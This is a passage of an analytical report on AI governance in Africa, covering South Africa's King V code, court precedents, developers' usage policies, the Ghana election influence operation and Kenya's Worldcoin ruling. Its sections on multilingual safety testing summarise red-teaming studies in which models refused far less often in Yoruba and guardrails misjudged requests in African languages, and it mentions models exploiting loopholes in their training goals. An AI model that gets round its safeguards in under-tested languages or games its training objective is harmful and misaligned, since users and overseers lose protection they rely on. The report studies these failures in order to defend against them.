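The JSE, the Johannesburg stock exchange, requires companies on its Main Board to apply the King Code and disclose how they do so in their annual reports, according to Baker McKenzie's *Corporate governance*. The exchange can censure or fine a company that breaks its listing rules, suspend trading in its shares or delist it, according to Natesan's *Hard Law Sets The Floor, The King Code Raises The Bar*. Natesan, who heads the Institute of Directors, wants the code to stay voluntary, arguing that boards facing legal penalties tend to do the minimum.

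The JSE has also made some King practices compulsory, such as those on which directors count as independent, but none of them appears to concern AI. So a listed bank may depart from the code's recommendations on AI as long as it says so and gives a reason.

The JSE has been rewriting its rules while companies adapt to King V. In *Governance Reforms for Listed Companies*, Trudgeon and Stoop date the revised requirements to 16 February 2026. According to the JSE (2026), using plain language and removing duplication cut their length by more than half. In May the exchange proposed further changes on corporate governance. Observer24's *JSE proposes changes to listing rules* reports that most large companies listed in both Namibia and South Africa have their primary listing in Johannesburg, so Namibian investors depend on these rules too.

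The Companies Act of 2008 governs unlisted companies as well as those on the exchange. Section 76 requires directors to act in good faith and for a proper purpose, to serve the company's best interests, and to use care, skill and diligence. A director must meet the standard of care that people could reasonably expect both of anyone in that job and of someone with that director's own knowledge and experience. On a bank's board, a former data scientist would have to notice more about a faulty credit model than a retired diplomat would.

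The Act mentions neither King V nor AI. A judge must decide what "reasonably" means, and a code that most large companies follow is an obvious source of guidance.

### What Principle 10 expects of a board

Principle 10 covers data, information and technology. The board sets the direction and approves the organisation's policies on buying, developing, using and distributing technology. It may delegate the detailed work to a risk committee but remains accountable. The principle does not require the full board to approve each AI system, so directors could approve one general policy and consider a particular product only after it went wrong.

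Once the policy is in place, the board should oversee how management carries it out. For AI, the main points are these:

- The organisation's AI follows nine values: ethics, human centricity, accountability, transparency, explainability, security, privacy, fairness and trustworthiness.
- It is clear who answers for decisions, actions, outputs and outcomes.
- People can oversee and override automated systems, to a degree that fits the risk to the organisation "and its stakeholders".
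- The risks of new technology stay within the limits that the board has decided to accept.
- Outside suppliers meet a minimum standard of assurance that their controls over significant risks work.
- The organisation manages the risks of letting third parties handle its data, including in other countries.

The phrase "and its stakeholders" is the best drafting in the list. A model that wrongly refuses home loans may cost a bank very little, since the bank never sees the interest it failed to earn. The family refused a loan bears most of the loss. If King V's test covered only risk to the organisation, a board could reasonably decide that such a model needed very little human supervision.

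The nine values are much weaker because King V sets no measure or threshold for any of them, and they can conflict, as when the most accurate model is also the hardest to explain. In *South Africa Trends and Developments*, Katz, Morrison and colleagues (2026) interpret transparency to include openness about data sources. A bank that rents a language model from a foreign developer can seldom provide this, because leading developers publish little about their training data. Taken literally, the value would rule out most models on the market, so boards will probably interpret it more loosely.

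The board should "consider" periodic assurance on the organisation's technology, either from its own auditors or from outside. A board that considers assurance and decides against it has still followed the recommendation.

The disclosure form covers the whole AI practice in one item. The board must state whether it is satisfied that accountability is clearly established, that people can oversee and override automated systems in proportion to the risk, and that it manages the ethical, legal and operational risks of new technologies effectively. The form has no space for the number of AI systems in use, what they decide or how often they fail. Its general directions call on boards to provide all material information, so a conscientious company would add more, but a company could also state only that its board is satisfied.

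### King in court

South African judges have referred to the King codes for about twenty years, though less decisively than lawyers' summaries suggest.

In the case that lawyers cite most, *Minister of Water Affairs and Forestry v Stilfontein Gold Mining Company* (2006), the High Court of South Africa fined the company's four directors R15,000 each for contempt of court. A court had ordered the company in 2005 to obey government directives on pumping out flooded mine shafts, including a contribution to the cost. The company did not comply, and all four directors resigned. The judge quoted the 2002 King report and found that the directors' conduct went against its recommendations. Werksmans takes the case to show that directors who ignore the King principles may breach their duty of care and skill.

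That reading is generous, because the judge convicted the directors of contempt of court and did not rule on whether they had been negligent. In *Kebble v Minister of Water Affairs* (2007), five judges of the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld an appeal against the conviction by three of the directors (the fourth had died) because the original order was too unclear to obey. They did not discuss King. Natesan cites the 2006 ruling as proof of the code's influence but leaves out the appeal.

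The next case concerned the state broadcaster, the SABC, whose board suspended its chief executive, Dali Mpofu, at a meeting in May 2008 without inviting him or the other two executive directors. In *Mpofu v South African Broadcasting Corporation Ltd and Others* (2008), the High Court of South Africa set aside the suspension, relying on the broadcasting statute, company law and the SABC's own charter and articles. The King code became important only in a 2009 ruling. According to Natesan, the court held the board to the King principles because the SABC is a public enterprise under the Public Finance Management Act, which a private bank is not.

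In 2015, a court ruled against a director who had relied on King III. The state oil company PetroSA, which was expecting a loss of R14.89 billion, had suspended her as chief financial officer, and she argued that King III and the Mpofu ruling entitled her to take part in the board's discussion. The court based its decision on the Companies Act and the common law. King III also recommended that directors with a conflict of interest leave the room. *Directors' Fiduciary Duties and the Common Law* (2016), a journal note on the case, points out that King III used "must" for legal duties and "should" for good practice, and that a court that enforced a "should" would arguably be making new law. This matters for AI because King V's recommendations on it are all of the "should" kind.

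The strongest precedent is the 2020 judgment against Dudu Myeni, former chair of South African Airways. She blocked a partnership with Emirates that guaranteed about $100 million a year in revenue, and delayed an Airbus aircraft deal on which a R5 billion government guarantee depended. According to AfricanLII's *Directors beware! Court declares Dudu Myeni (former SAA chair) delinquent director* (2020), the High Court found that she had not shown the leadership required by the Companies Act, King III and public finance law. The court declared her a delinquent director for life, which bars her from company boards, though the Act lets a court relax such an order later.

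That judgment refers to King III alongside two statutes, but the order rests on the Companies Act, which requires misconduct as serious as gross negligence or wilful harm. The outcome would surely have been the same without the code. Slides by the law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr (2025) give the case about the right weight by describing King as an emerging yardstick for directors' duties, but a voluntary one.

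None of these cases involved technology. A claimant in an AI case would have to persuade a judge that reasonable boards now do what Principle 10 recommends. Natesan argues that the more widely boards adopt a practice, the more likely a court is to treat it as the reasonable standard. This is plausible, and it means King V's legal weight will grow only if companies take its AI provisions seriously in the next few years.

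### Is AI oversight now a fiduciary duty?

Molebale (2026), in *Why AI is a boardroom liability under the new King V framework*, published by the law firm CMS, argues that technology oversight "has become a fiduciary duty" and that King V imposes it on every South African board. But HSF Kramer, another law firm, says that King V does not create legally binding duties on its own, because it is neither an Act of Parliament nor a ministerial regulation.

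HSF Kramer is right about the law. The word "fiduciary" is also a poor fit. Fiduciary duties are duties of loyalty, such as avoiding conflicts of interest and not using the company for private gain. The duty to use care, skill and diligence is separate, although lawyers often lump the two together. Directors who never ask how their bank's credit model works are probably careless rather than disloyal. The distinction matters because a company that sues directors for carelessness generally has to prove that a reasonable director would have acted differently and that the failure caused the loss.

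Molebale also overstates what boards must disclose, writing that they must report how they identified technology risks, monitored outcomes and responded to material failures. The disclosure form requires something close to this for cyber-attacks and privacy breaches, where the board must state whether it is satisfied with the response to significant incidents. It has no equivalent for an AI system that made bad decisions. Katz and colleagues similarly describe a requirement to disclose the actions taken to monitor technology, but the form contains no such requirement.

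Section 76 of South Africa's Companies Act already covers AI, because it has no exception for any kind of business decision. Once a company relies on a model for a large share of its lending, directors who never inquire into it are taking the same sort of risk as directors who never read the accounts. King V makes ignorance harder to excuse, since a board that has publicly declared itself satisfied with its controls will have to show what satisfied it. Computershare's *King V practical application* suggests evidence that would help, including formal delegation, clear reporting lines to the full board, and thresholds for referring incidents to the directors.

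The same evidence also protects directors. Under the Act's "business judgment rule", a director has a defence if she took reasonably diligent steps to inform herself, had no conflict of interest and had a rational basis for believing the decision was in the company's best interests. A board that followed Principle 10 carefully could approve a model that turned out to discriminate against thousands of customers and still escape liability.

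Those customers could not use section 76 in any case, because directors owe their duties to the company. According to slides by Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr, the Act gives no formal recognition to stakeholders other than shareholders, and even shareholders have no direct claim for a breach of fiduciary duty. A borrower whom an algorithm treats unfairly has to rely on other statutes.

### South Africa without a national AI policy

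King V would be easier to apply if the state had defined which uses of AI are dangerous. In August 2024, the communications department published a policy framework that, according to Clyde & Co, suggested a comprehensive AI law on the European model. A draft national policy followed in April 2026. The government withdrew it that month, as Whitehead reported, and had not replaced it by early December. The action plan that President Ramaphosa promised in November is due by February 2027, but it will not be a statute.

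In practice, each board must work out for itself what "commensurate with the level of risk" means. Two banks with identical models could reach different answers, and no regulator has published a list of high-risk uses that would show which is right.

Boards do have some hard law to follow. Katz and colleagues list the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013, which covers profiling, automated decisions and sending data abroad, and a 2024 Reserve Bank directive on cyber risk in payments. Clyde & Co adds a joint standard on cybersecurity from the two main financial regulators. These rules protect data and systems fairly well, but none requires anyone to show a regulator that an AI model gives good answers before using it.

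A private code is therefore being used for part of a government's job, without a government's powers or resources. The Institute of Directors can revise a recommendation but cannot inspect a company, and the JSE is better equipped to check whether a disclosure exists than whether a credit model is fair.

### Codes in Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda

Other African countries have codes of their own, and most are older than the AI products that boards now have to oversee.

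| Country | Main code or guidance | AI | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | King V, 2025 | Specific recommendations in Principle 10 | The JSE, for listed companies |
| Nigeria | Nigerian Code of Corporate Governance, 2018 | No specific provision | The Financial Reporting Council monitors; sector regulators can press harder |
| Kenya | Capital Markets Authority code, 2015 | No specific provision | The Authority, for companies that issue securities to the public |
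| Rwanda | Central bank's AI guidelines, 2026 | The whole document | The central bank, for financial institutions |

Under Nigeria's code, as under King, companies apply the principles and explain how. Directors can derive a duty to supervise AI from the code's general provisions on risk. Nigerian financial regulators also expect boards to oversee algorithmic decisions. This expectation is more specific than the code, but outsiders cannot easily enforce it.

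Kenya's code follows the "apply or explain" principle, and its regulator, the Capital Markets Authority, has statutory powers and scores listed companies on their governance. If the Authority added a few questions on AI to this scoring, it would learn more about how Kenyan companies use AI than the JSE will learn from King V's form. It could do this without a new Act, which matters because the Senate is about to shelve the AI Bill.

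Rwanda is an exception. It has only about ten listed companies, so a stock exchange code can do little there. The central bank's guidelines apply directly to banks and give them better guidance than King V, which recommends neither an AI inventory nor impact assessments. But Rwanda has no equivalent guidelines for hospitals or telecoms companies, whereas King V is written for every sector.

### What companies disclose

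There is almost no evidence yet of what companies report about AI under King V. The code took effect only this year, so companies whose financial year ends in December will publish their first full King V reports in 2027, and those whose financial year starts in July will not do so until late 2027. Early adopters may have reported sooner, but no published survey covers them.

Natesan told IT-Online that governance reporting under King IV was often boilerplate and too general, partly because companies chose their own format. The Institute's remedy is the standard form, which will make reports easier to compare and expose companies that skip a practice without comment. On AI, though, the form is likely to produce the same sentence from every company. If forty banks and insurers all report that they are "satisfied", a reader can't tell how they differ.

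A company could fix much of this by reporting how many of its AI systems make or recommend decisions about customers, how often staff overrule them, and how many it has withdrawn for poor performance. Nothing in the form prevents companies from adding these figures now.

It is also unclear whether better oversight slows AI adoption. HSF Kramer expects King V to require time and money from boards and thinks uptake may be slow. Molebale replies that good governance helps companies adopt AI, citing MIT Sloan research that found more successful AI projects at companies with mature governance. That research cannot settle the question, because well-managed companies are likely to be better at both governance and AI projects. South African banks already use AI for credit scoring and fraud detection, so the code will at most change how they use it.

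### A bank board approves a foreign model

A listed bank in Johannesburg might want to use an American language model to assess personal loan applications. The model would read each applicant's bank statements and supporting letters, then recommend approval or refusal. Management would bring the proposal to the board's risk committee.

Directors who take Principle 10 seriously will stop several kinds of bad proposal. They will send a project back to management if no executive answers for the model's decisions. They will check that the proposal fits the bank's approved policy and that the bank has a plan for customers' data on foreign servers. The supplier's terms may limit how much assurance the bank can get about the supplier's controls, but the directors can refuse to buy, and they should if the supplier offers none.

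Directors should spend the most time on human override. Suppose that the bank gets 10,000 applications a month and the model recommends refusing 4,000. Management proposes that two loan officers review the refusals. If each works 160 hours a month, they would have just under five minutes per case, hardly enough to read the model's summary. Giving each case 15 minutes would take more than six officers. The code contains neither figure, but a director who does this calculation can see that two officers could not provide a meaningful override, and that the risk to applicants justifies a more thorough review.

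The board approves the larger team. In its next annual disclosure it states that it is satisfied.

The bank could still miss poor results for informal traders or for letters in isiZulu, because the recommendation on fairness does not specify a test and the bank, like the lender in Lagos, might check only overall accuracy. The supplier might also update the model in June, after the bank tested it in March. Principle 10 has no provision on retesting, so unless the contract requires the supplier to give notice of updates, the directors may remain satisfied on the basis of tests of an older version.

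King V gives an applicant who is refused a loan no right to an explanation or an appeal. She must rely on the National Credit Act, which entitles her to written reasons on request, and on the data protection law, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Because loan officers review every refusal, the bank can argue, as the Lagos lender could, that a machine did not decide alone. The review that the board insisted on may therefore weaken her rights under the data protection law, though she is still better off with an officer who has time to read her file.

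The code also does not address problems that arise across the industry. South Africa's five largest banks hold about nine-tenths of the sector's assets. If three of them rented the same model, an applicant it misjudged at one bank would be misjudged at the other two, yet each board could truthfully report that its own controls were working. Only a financial regulator could see the pattern, and only after requiring every bank to disclose which model it uses.

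## Rules set by foreign AI developers

A bank in Johannesburg that pays to use an American AI model also accepts the developer's rules, which no African legislature voted on. These rules are easier to enforce than most statutes because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can quickly close an account or withdraw a model without going to court.

### Who can invoke the rules

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, such as running scams or building weapons. It is part of the contract, so customers owe a duty to follow it to the developer, not to the people they might harm. A Ghanaian who loses money to a scammer using ChatGPT can report the scammer's account but probably cannot sue under the policy.

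Foreign AI developers usually penalize violations of their rules by closing accounts. They investigate and decide each case and hear any appeal. They also choose the countries where they sell, and they can stop selling in one without consulting its government.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's plan for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release and which safeguards it needs first. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) describes three, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's second version, from 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and AI that improves itself. Google's, which was in its third version by 2025, covers misuse, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend. OpenAI's 2025 version and Anthropic's original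 2023 framework set the threshold for the worst harm at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Developer's rule | What an African customer can invoke | What an African government can invoke |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Whatever the developer promised in the contract | Nothing, though it can report abuse and prosecute the abuser under its own law |
| Account ban | The developer's appeal process | Nothing |
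| Country availability | Notice or refund terms, if the contract has any | Nothing |
| Frontier safety framework | Nothing | Nothing directly |

American hard law partly backs the rules in the last row. California's SB-53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework, and New York's RAISE Act requires a safety protocol before deployment. Kenya cannot enforce either law, but it could send evidence of a broken promise to a regulator that can.

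African statutes give customers a little more protection. South Africa's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act protects individual consumers even when the contract names a foreign governing law. Its protections mostly cover disclosure, secure payment and cooling-off periods, so they would not help someone who received bad advice from a model.

### The Ghana election case

Before Ghana's presidential election on 7 December 2024, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that were writing comments and articles supporting the vice-president, Mahamudu Bawumia, and opposing the former president, John Mahama. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) links the accounts to DigitSol, a company with offices in the United Arab Emirates and Ghana.

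The operation centred on a website for a supposed youth initiative called Empowering Ghana, which gave a street address in Australia and had branded accounts on six social networks. The operators would ask ChatGPT for 30 short comments praising a Bawumia policy, then publish all 30 from one account under a single Empowering Ghana post.

Few real people seem to have noticed the operation. The Instagram account had about 900,000 followers, but many were probably fake, since more than half also followed the same account about Australian legislation. The X account had 1,535 followers. OpenAI rated the operation's impact 2 on a six-point scale, and Bawumia lost the election.

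OpenAI deserves credit for acting before the vote, but the ban only took away a writing tool. The website and social media accounts, which OpenAI did not control, kept publishing until the day after the election. Two months later, OpenAI published its findings, which do not mention any warning to Ghana's Electoral Commission.

If Ghanaian authorities had known, the police could have investigated DigitSol's local office. Ghana's Political Parties Act bars non-citizens from funding parties and requires parties to declare their election spending, so the Commission could have asked Bawumia's party whether it had paid DigitSol or accepted its work as a gift. OpenAI published nothing to suggest that the party had done either. Prosecuting anyone for the posts would have been harder, since praising a candidate under a false name is not clearly a crime. To learn who had opened the ChatGPT accounts,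 the police would have needed OpenAI's cooperation or a slow request through American authorities.

The Commission could still set up a contact point with the main developers before the next election and ask them to report any operation aimed at Ghanaian voters as soon as they find it. This wouldn't require a new law, but the developers would be free to refuse.

Developers have responded unevenly to reports from outsiders. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, found 171 bot accounts using AI to influence the same election and sent its findings to OpenAI and X. According to a Rest of World report in the AI Incident Database, two of the accounts had been suspended and two restricted when it was written, and neither company answered the journalists' questions. Any connection between this network and DigitSol is unconfirmed.

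Banned users can also go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom that came back a year after OpenAI first exposed it. This time the operators also tried to use other companies' tools to make videos for YouTube and TikTok. A ban by one developer is much less effective if the others don't learn of it.

### The US restrictions on Anthropic's models

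On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers but kept its other models available.

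Accounts of the restriction's scope differ slightly. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) describes the Commerce Secretary's letter as covering any location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside the country. Under that description, an American living in Cape Town would also have lost access. The difference had no practical effect because everyone lost access.

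The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

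South African users therefore lost only what American users also lost. The models had been on sale for three days, so few South African businesses can have come to depend on them. The South African government could have protested, but trade agreements generally let states restrict exports for national security.

In Afriwise's *Government Restrictions on access to AI*, the law firm ENS warns that a government restriction on access to an AI model would probably not count automatically as force majeure, the contract rule that excuses a party when outside events make performance impossible. A South African company that sells a service built on a withdrawn model could still owe that service to its customers. ENS recommends contract clauses on switching models, retrieving data and ending the contract after a long outage. It also suggests that directors who ignore their company's dependence on one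 supplier may breach their duty of care.

A switching clause that obliges the supplier to offer an equivalent model is little use if the same order also covers that model. A safer fallback would be a model from a company in another country or an open-weight model, which the customer can download and run on its own machines.

A future order could also treat South Africans worse than Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A developer that can do this reliably could obey such an order by cutting off only foreigners, and would then have fewer American customers pressing for a quick settlement.

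### Agreements between developers and governments

Rwanda has the most developed agreement with a frontier developer. On 17 February 2026 it signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the company's first with an African government to cover several sectors. Anthropic is to support the health ministry's plans on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths, and to give government software teams its tools, training and credits for using its models. The memorandum also includes a 2025 education agreement that provides 2,000 Claude Pro licences for teachers and an AI learning companion for use in eight African countries.

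The promises on safety are vague. Anthropic's announcement refers to AI that people can use "safely and independently". The announcement from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, refers to responsible deployment and local needs. Officials told The New Times that the agreement would strengthen safeguards on safety, data protection and ethics. Neither announcement mentions testing models in Kinyarwanda, reporting incidents to the ministry or giving notice before withdrawing a model.

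Four months later, the American order applied to Rwanda despite the memorandum, and Rwanda's government developers lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Anthropic could not have promised to defy its own government, but it could have promised, with little burden to itself, to help move public services to another model.

As with the African Union's memorandum with Google, the developer gains users and goodwill, and the African side gets tools it would otherwise have to buy. A ministry should ask for safety terms before it signs, when it has the most bargaining power.

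### Do safety tests designed abroad work in Africa?

Developers' frameworks rely on tests mostly designed in rich countries. Ireri and colleagues argue that the results may not apply in Africa. Their paper is conceptual and includes no tests. They define what counts as a severe risk, propose ways to find such risks in African settings, and ask whether Africa needs its own tests.

The definition adapts the developers' threshold of $200 billion in damage, which would equal about 150 per cent of Kenya's GDP but 6 per cent of the United Kingdom's. The paper therefore replaces the fixed sum with 5 per cent of a country's GDP, and keeps thousands of deaths or grave injuries as the alternative criterion. Kenya's threshold would be about $6.5 billion. An attack on mobile money that cost Kenyans $10 billion would be a national disaster but fall far below the developers' threshold.

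The new threshold is probably too low for the smallest economies. São Tomé and Príncipe's would be about $41 million, and thieves took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 without frontier AI. To address this, the paper also requires that the harm be sudden and that it would not have happened without frontier AI. The second condition may be too strict, since it would exclude a massacre that AI-written incitement made worse but did not cause.

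The paper suggests finding the risks by working back from past disasters, asking local experts for probabilities, imagining several futures, and tracing how control over a system can fail. The last method suits African conditions best. For example, a developer may call an AI agent safe because a person can stop it at any moment, but this safeguard fails if the person's internet connection drops, even though the model has not changed. Only about 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, so a clinic there could easily face this problem.

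The same paper also makes a case against separate African tests, at least for misalignment:

1. Developers train models by the same mathematics everywhere. A model that has learned to exploit a loophole in its training goal will exploit it in Lagos as it does in London.
2. African developers use the same model designs as everyone else, so they inherit the same weaknesses.
3. African data do differ, but they are part of the whole range of human behaviour. Unfamiliar conditions expose faults that a model already had and do not create a new kind of fault.

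The third step is the weakest, because a model trained on very little African data may fail in African settings so often that the distinction matters little to the people affected. The conclusion is still reasonable. It counts against a special African theory of misalignment but leaves good reason to run ordinary misalignment tests in African languages and on unreliable networks.

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) reports António Guterres's view that when countries align their testing, a technology that is safe in one country will be safe in others. Orembo, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, objects that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common limits for cyber-attacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, with the first two based mainly on expected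 harm.

Both sides are partly right, because some test results apply in every country and others don't. A model that cannot explain how to grow a pathogen in London cannot do so in Lagos, so African institutes gain little by repeating that test. But whether a model refuses to explain may depend on the language of the question, and how much damage follows depends on local hospitals and the size of the economy. Africa's few testers should concentrate on refusals and local damage.

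Cost is less of an obstacle than the paper suggests. It estimates that a project needing 50 million output tokens, at $10 per million, would cost up to $6,000 a month. At that price the tokens would cost $500, so $6,000 is probably the yearly total. Paying native speakers to judge the answers is likely to cost more than the tokens.

### How well safeguards work in African languages

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own safety body, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can be less effective when people write in languages with little training data or mix languages.

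*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurements, covering ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiZulu. An AI model wrote scenarios for each country, with two harmless and two harmful requests per scenario. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the requests and reviewed the machine translations. Another model then scored the answers of ten AI models from 0 to 100. Five of the ten models show the pattern.

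| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap between English and African languages has almost closed for the best commercial model, but it is very wide for Llama 3.1 8B, a small free model that a start-up might choose to save money. An OpenAI model did the scoring, which may have biased the results towards OpenAI's Luna, though the researchers also had people check a sample of the scores.

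Many companies use a guardrail, a smaller model that screens requests for harmful content before they reach the main model. Nearly half of the guardrails in the study scored 53.1 per cent or less at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages, barely better than chance. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to let harmful requests through, while others blocked harmless ones. A small guardrail the researchers trained on their own data performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size, so a Nigerian bank could afford to run something similar.

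A low rate of harmful answers can also be misleading. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with a dangerous request only because their reply was too garbled to be useful. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) had native speakers score six older models on 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Refusal rates reached 69 per cent in English but were as low as zero in Yoruba. One of the models, Aya 101, understood only 28 per cent of the Yoruba prompts, although its developer had trained it on African languages.

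A regulator should ask for a model's comprehension score alongside its safety score, because a model can appear safe in Yoruba partly by failing to understand harmful prompts. Suppose a model understands 28 of 100 harmful prompts and gives dangerous answers to 14 of those 28. A test that counts only dangerous answers would give a rate of 14 per cent, but the rate among the prompts it understood is 50 per cent. If the next version understands 90 prompts and its refusals do not improve, it would give dangerous answers to about 45.

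### Who runs the tests

Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Vij et al. (2026) describe one of the network's joint exercises, which put over 6,000 prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Singapore led the exercise and ran the Kiswahili tests on its own platform. Kenyans annotated and analysed the answers.

In a later exercise on AI agents, Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise. Canada didn't run one either, so poverty cannot fully explain this. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice its errors had no control over the scoring tools.

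Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African researchers had a high degree of independence in only two: a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African study of sentiment in social media posts. Those teams controlled both the design and the computing power. The other ten depended on support such as free credits from the companies whose models they were testing, or on foreign partners who made the main decisions.

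Government interest is also limited. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found concrete work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8 per cent of the states measured. Volunteers have filled some of the gap. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, backed the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, for which 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempted attacks on AI models. The organisers kept 4,216 as verified tests.

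None of the twelve projects had access to a model before release, so their findings came too late to affect the developer's decision to release it. A developer could fix this by committing, in its frontier safety framework, to let an African team test refusals in a few major languages during the weeks when American and British testers already have the model. Rwanda is well placed to ask for this because it has an agreement with Anthropic, a national language that *AfriGuard* does not cover, and recorded questions from its health workers to use in testing.

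## Binding law and the evidence on whether soft law works

Foreign developers can cut off an African customer without going to court, but African judges and regulators also have powers over foreign companies. In May 2025 a Kenyan judge ordered a group of companies to delete the iris scans they had unlawfully collected in the country. She relied mainly on a data protection statute that Parliament passed in 2019, six years before Kenya had an AI strategy.

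African governance texts written specifically for AI are mainly soft law. About seventeen African states have an AI strategy, and no African country had an AI statute when the World Bank counted in 2026. But companies that use AI must obey general statutes whether or not a strategy exists, and fines and court orders come from those statutes.

### Statutes that already apply to AI

The most important binding laws are data protection laws, which limit what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, give those people rights over it, and usually create a regulator. iAfrica counts around 45 African countries with such a law, of which 39 have a working authority, up from fewer than 10 in 2015. Ambrock's *Data Protection in Tanzania's Digital Jungle* names only five countries without one, which would make the total 50. CSEA's *Towards A Sustainable Regional Data Governance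 Model In Africa* counts 36 in 2024, up from 12 in 2012. The counts probably differ over what qualifies as a data protection law, but the number has clearly grown.

Most African countries also have some law on cybercrime, consumer protection or competition. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) compares South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, and concludes that each has rules on data, finance, cybersecurity and consumers that may already require companies to assess risks and account for their actions. These rules apply to AI by default, just as cloning a banker's voice to steal money is fraud whatever software is used.

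Binding law at the continental level is more limited, since few states have ratified the Malabo Convention. Trade law may do more. According to TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026), states that ratify the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area must align their national laws with a common standard within five years.

Okolo and Raji consider data protection law insufficient for regulating AI because it covers only personal data. If a farming app analyses a photo of a diseased leaf and recommends a ruinous dose of pesticide, it has processed no personal data, so the data regulator has no case. The farmer would have to rely on consumer law or a negligence claim.

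Some of these laws were also never put into practice. Seychelles passed a data protection act in 2002 but never implemented it, and replaced it in 2023, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*. Botswana replaced its 2018 act after six years, partly because it left the regulator's independence and powers unclear. Regulators are also short of money. In September 2026 Abdoulaye Tall, who chairs the law committee of Senegal's National Assembly, called for African data regulators to get more resources, according to allAfrica's *Un parlementaire sénégalais plaide pour le renforcement des moyens des autorités* (2026). An unenforced statute gives people little more than a strategy does, although a court can still give it effect.

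### Kenya and Worldcoin

Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Its operators scan people's irises with a device called the Orb to prove that each account belongs to a different person. In Kenya they paid people in tokens worth about KSh 7,000 (roughly $50). More than 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of the launch, about a quarter of the project's customers worldwide, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*.

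In June 2022, Kenya's data protection commissioner told the companies behind Worldcoin to restrict their data processing, but they replied that they would continue. In August 2023, the Kenyan constitutional law group Katiba Institute and four other organisations went to court, naming the commissioner among the respondents.

In the High Court of Kenya case *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the companies argued that only people whose irises had been scanned could sue, and that the organisations should have complained to the commissioner first. Justice Roselyne Aburili rejected both arguments. She held that the 2010 Constitution allows anyone to sue in the public interest, and that the organisations could not have complained to the commissioner because only a person whose data is at stake can use that procedure. The companies also objected that they had not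 been properly served with court papers abroad, but she held that they had given up this objection by taking part in the case through Kenyan lawyers.

On the substance, the judge found four breaches of the Data Protection Act:

- The companies processed data before registering with the commissioner (section 18).
- They had no lawful basis for the processing (section 30).
- They had not carried out the impact assessment that the Act requires, although they said they had submitted one (section 31).
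- People's consent was not free, specific or informed (section 2). The tokens were an inducement, and some operators installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf.

The judge barred the companies from collecting more data without a proper assessment or by offering cryptocurrency rewards. She also quashed their decision to collect the data and gave them seven days to delete it under the commissioner's supervision. The commissioner's office has since said that the companies fully erased the scans, according to RegTech Africa. The orders included no fine or compensation.

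This is the best African example of hard law working against a foreign technology company, but it took almost three years from the commissioner's first instruction, and private organisations had to complete the enforcement. Enforcement would be harder against an AI developer that sells through a website and has no agent in Kenya. Deleting records also does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

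### Nigeria and Meta

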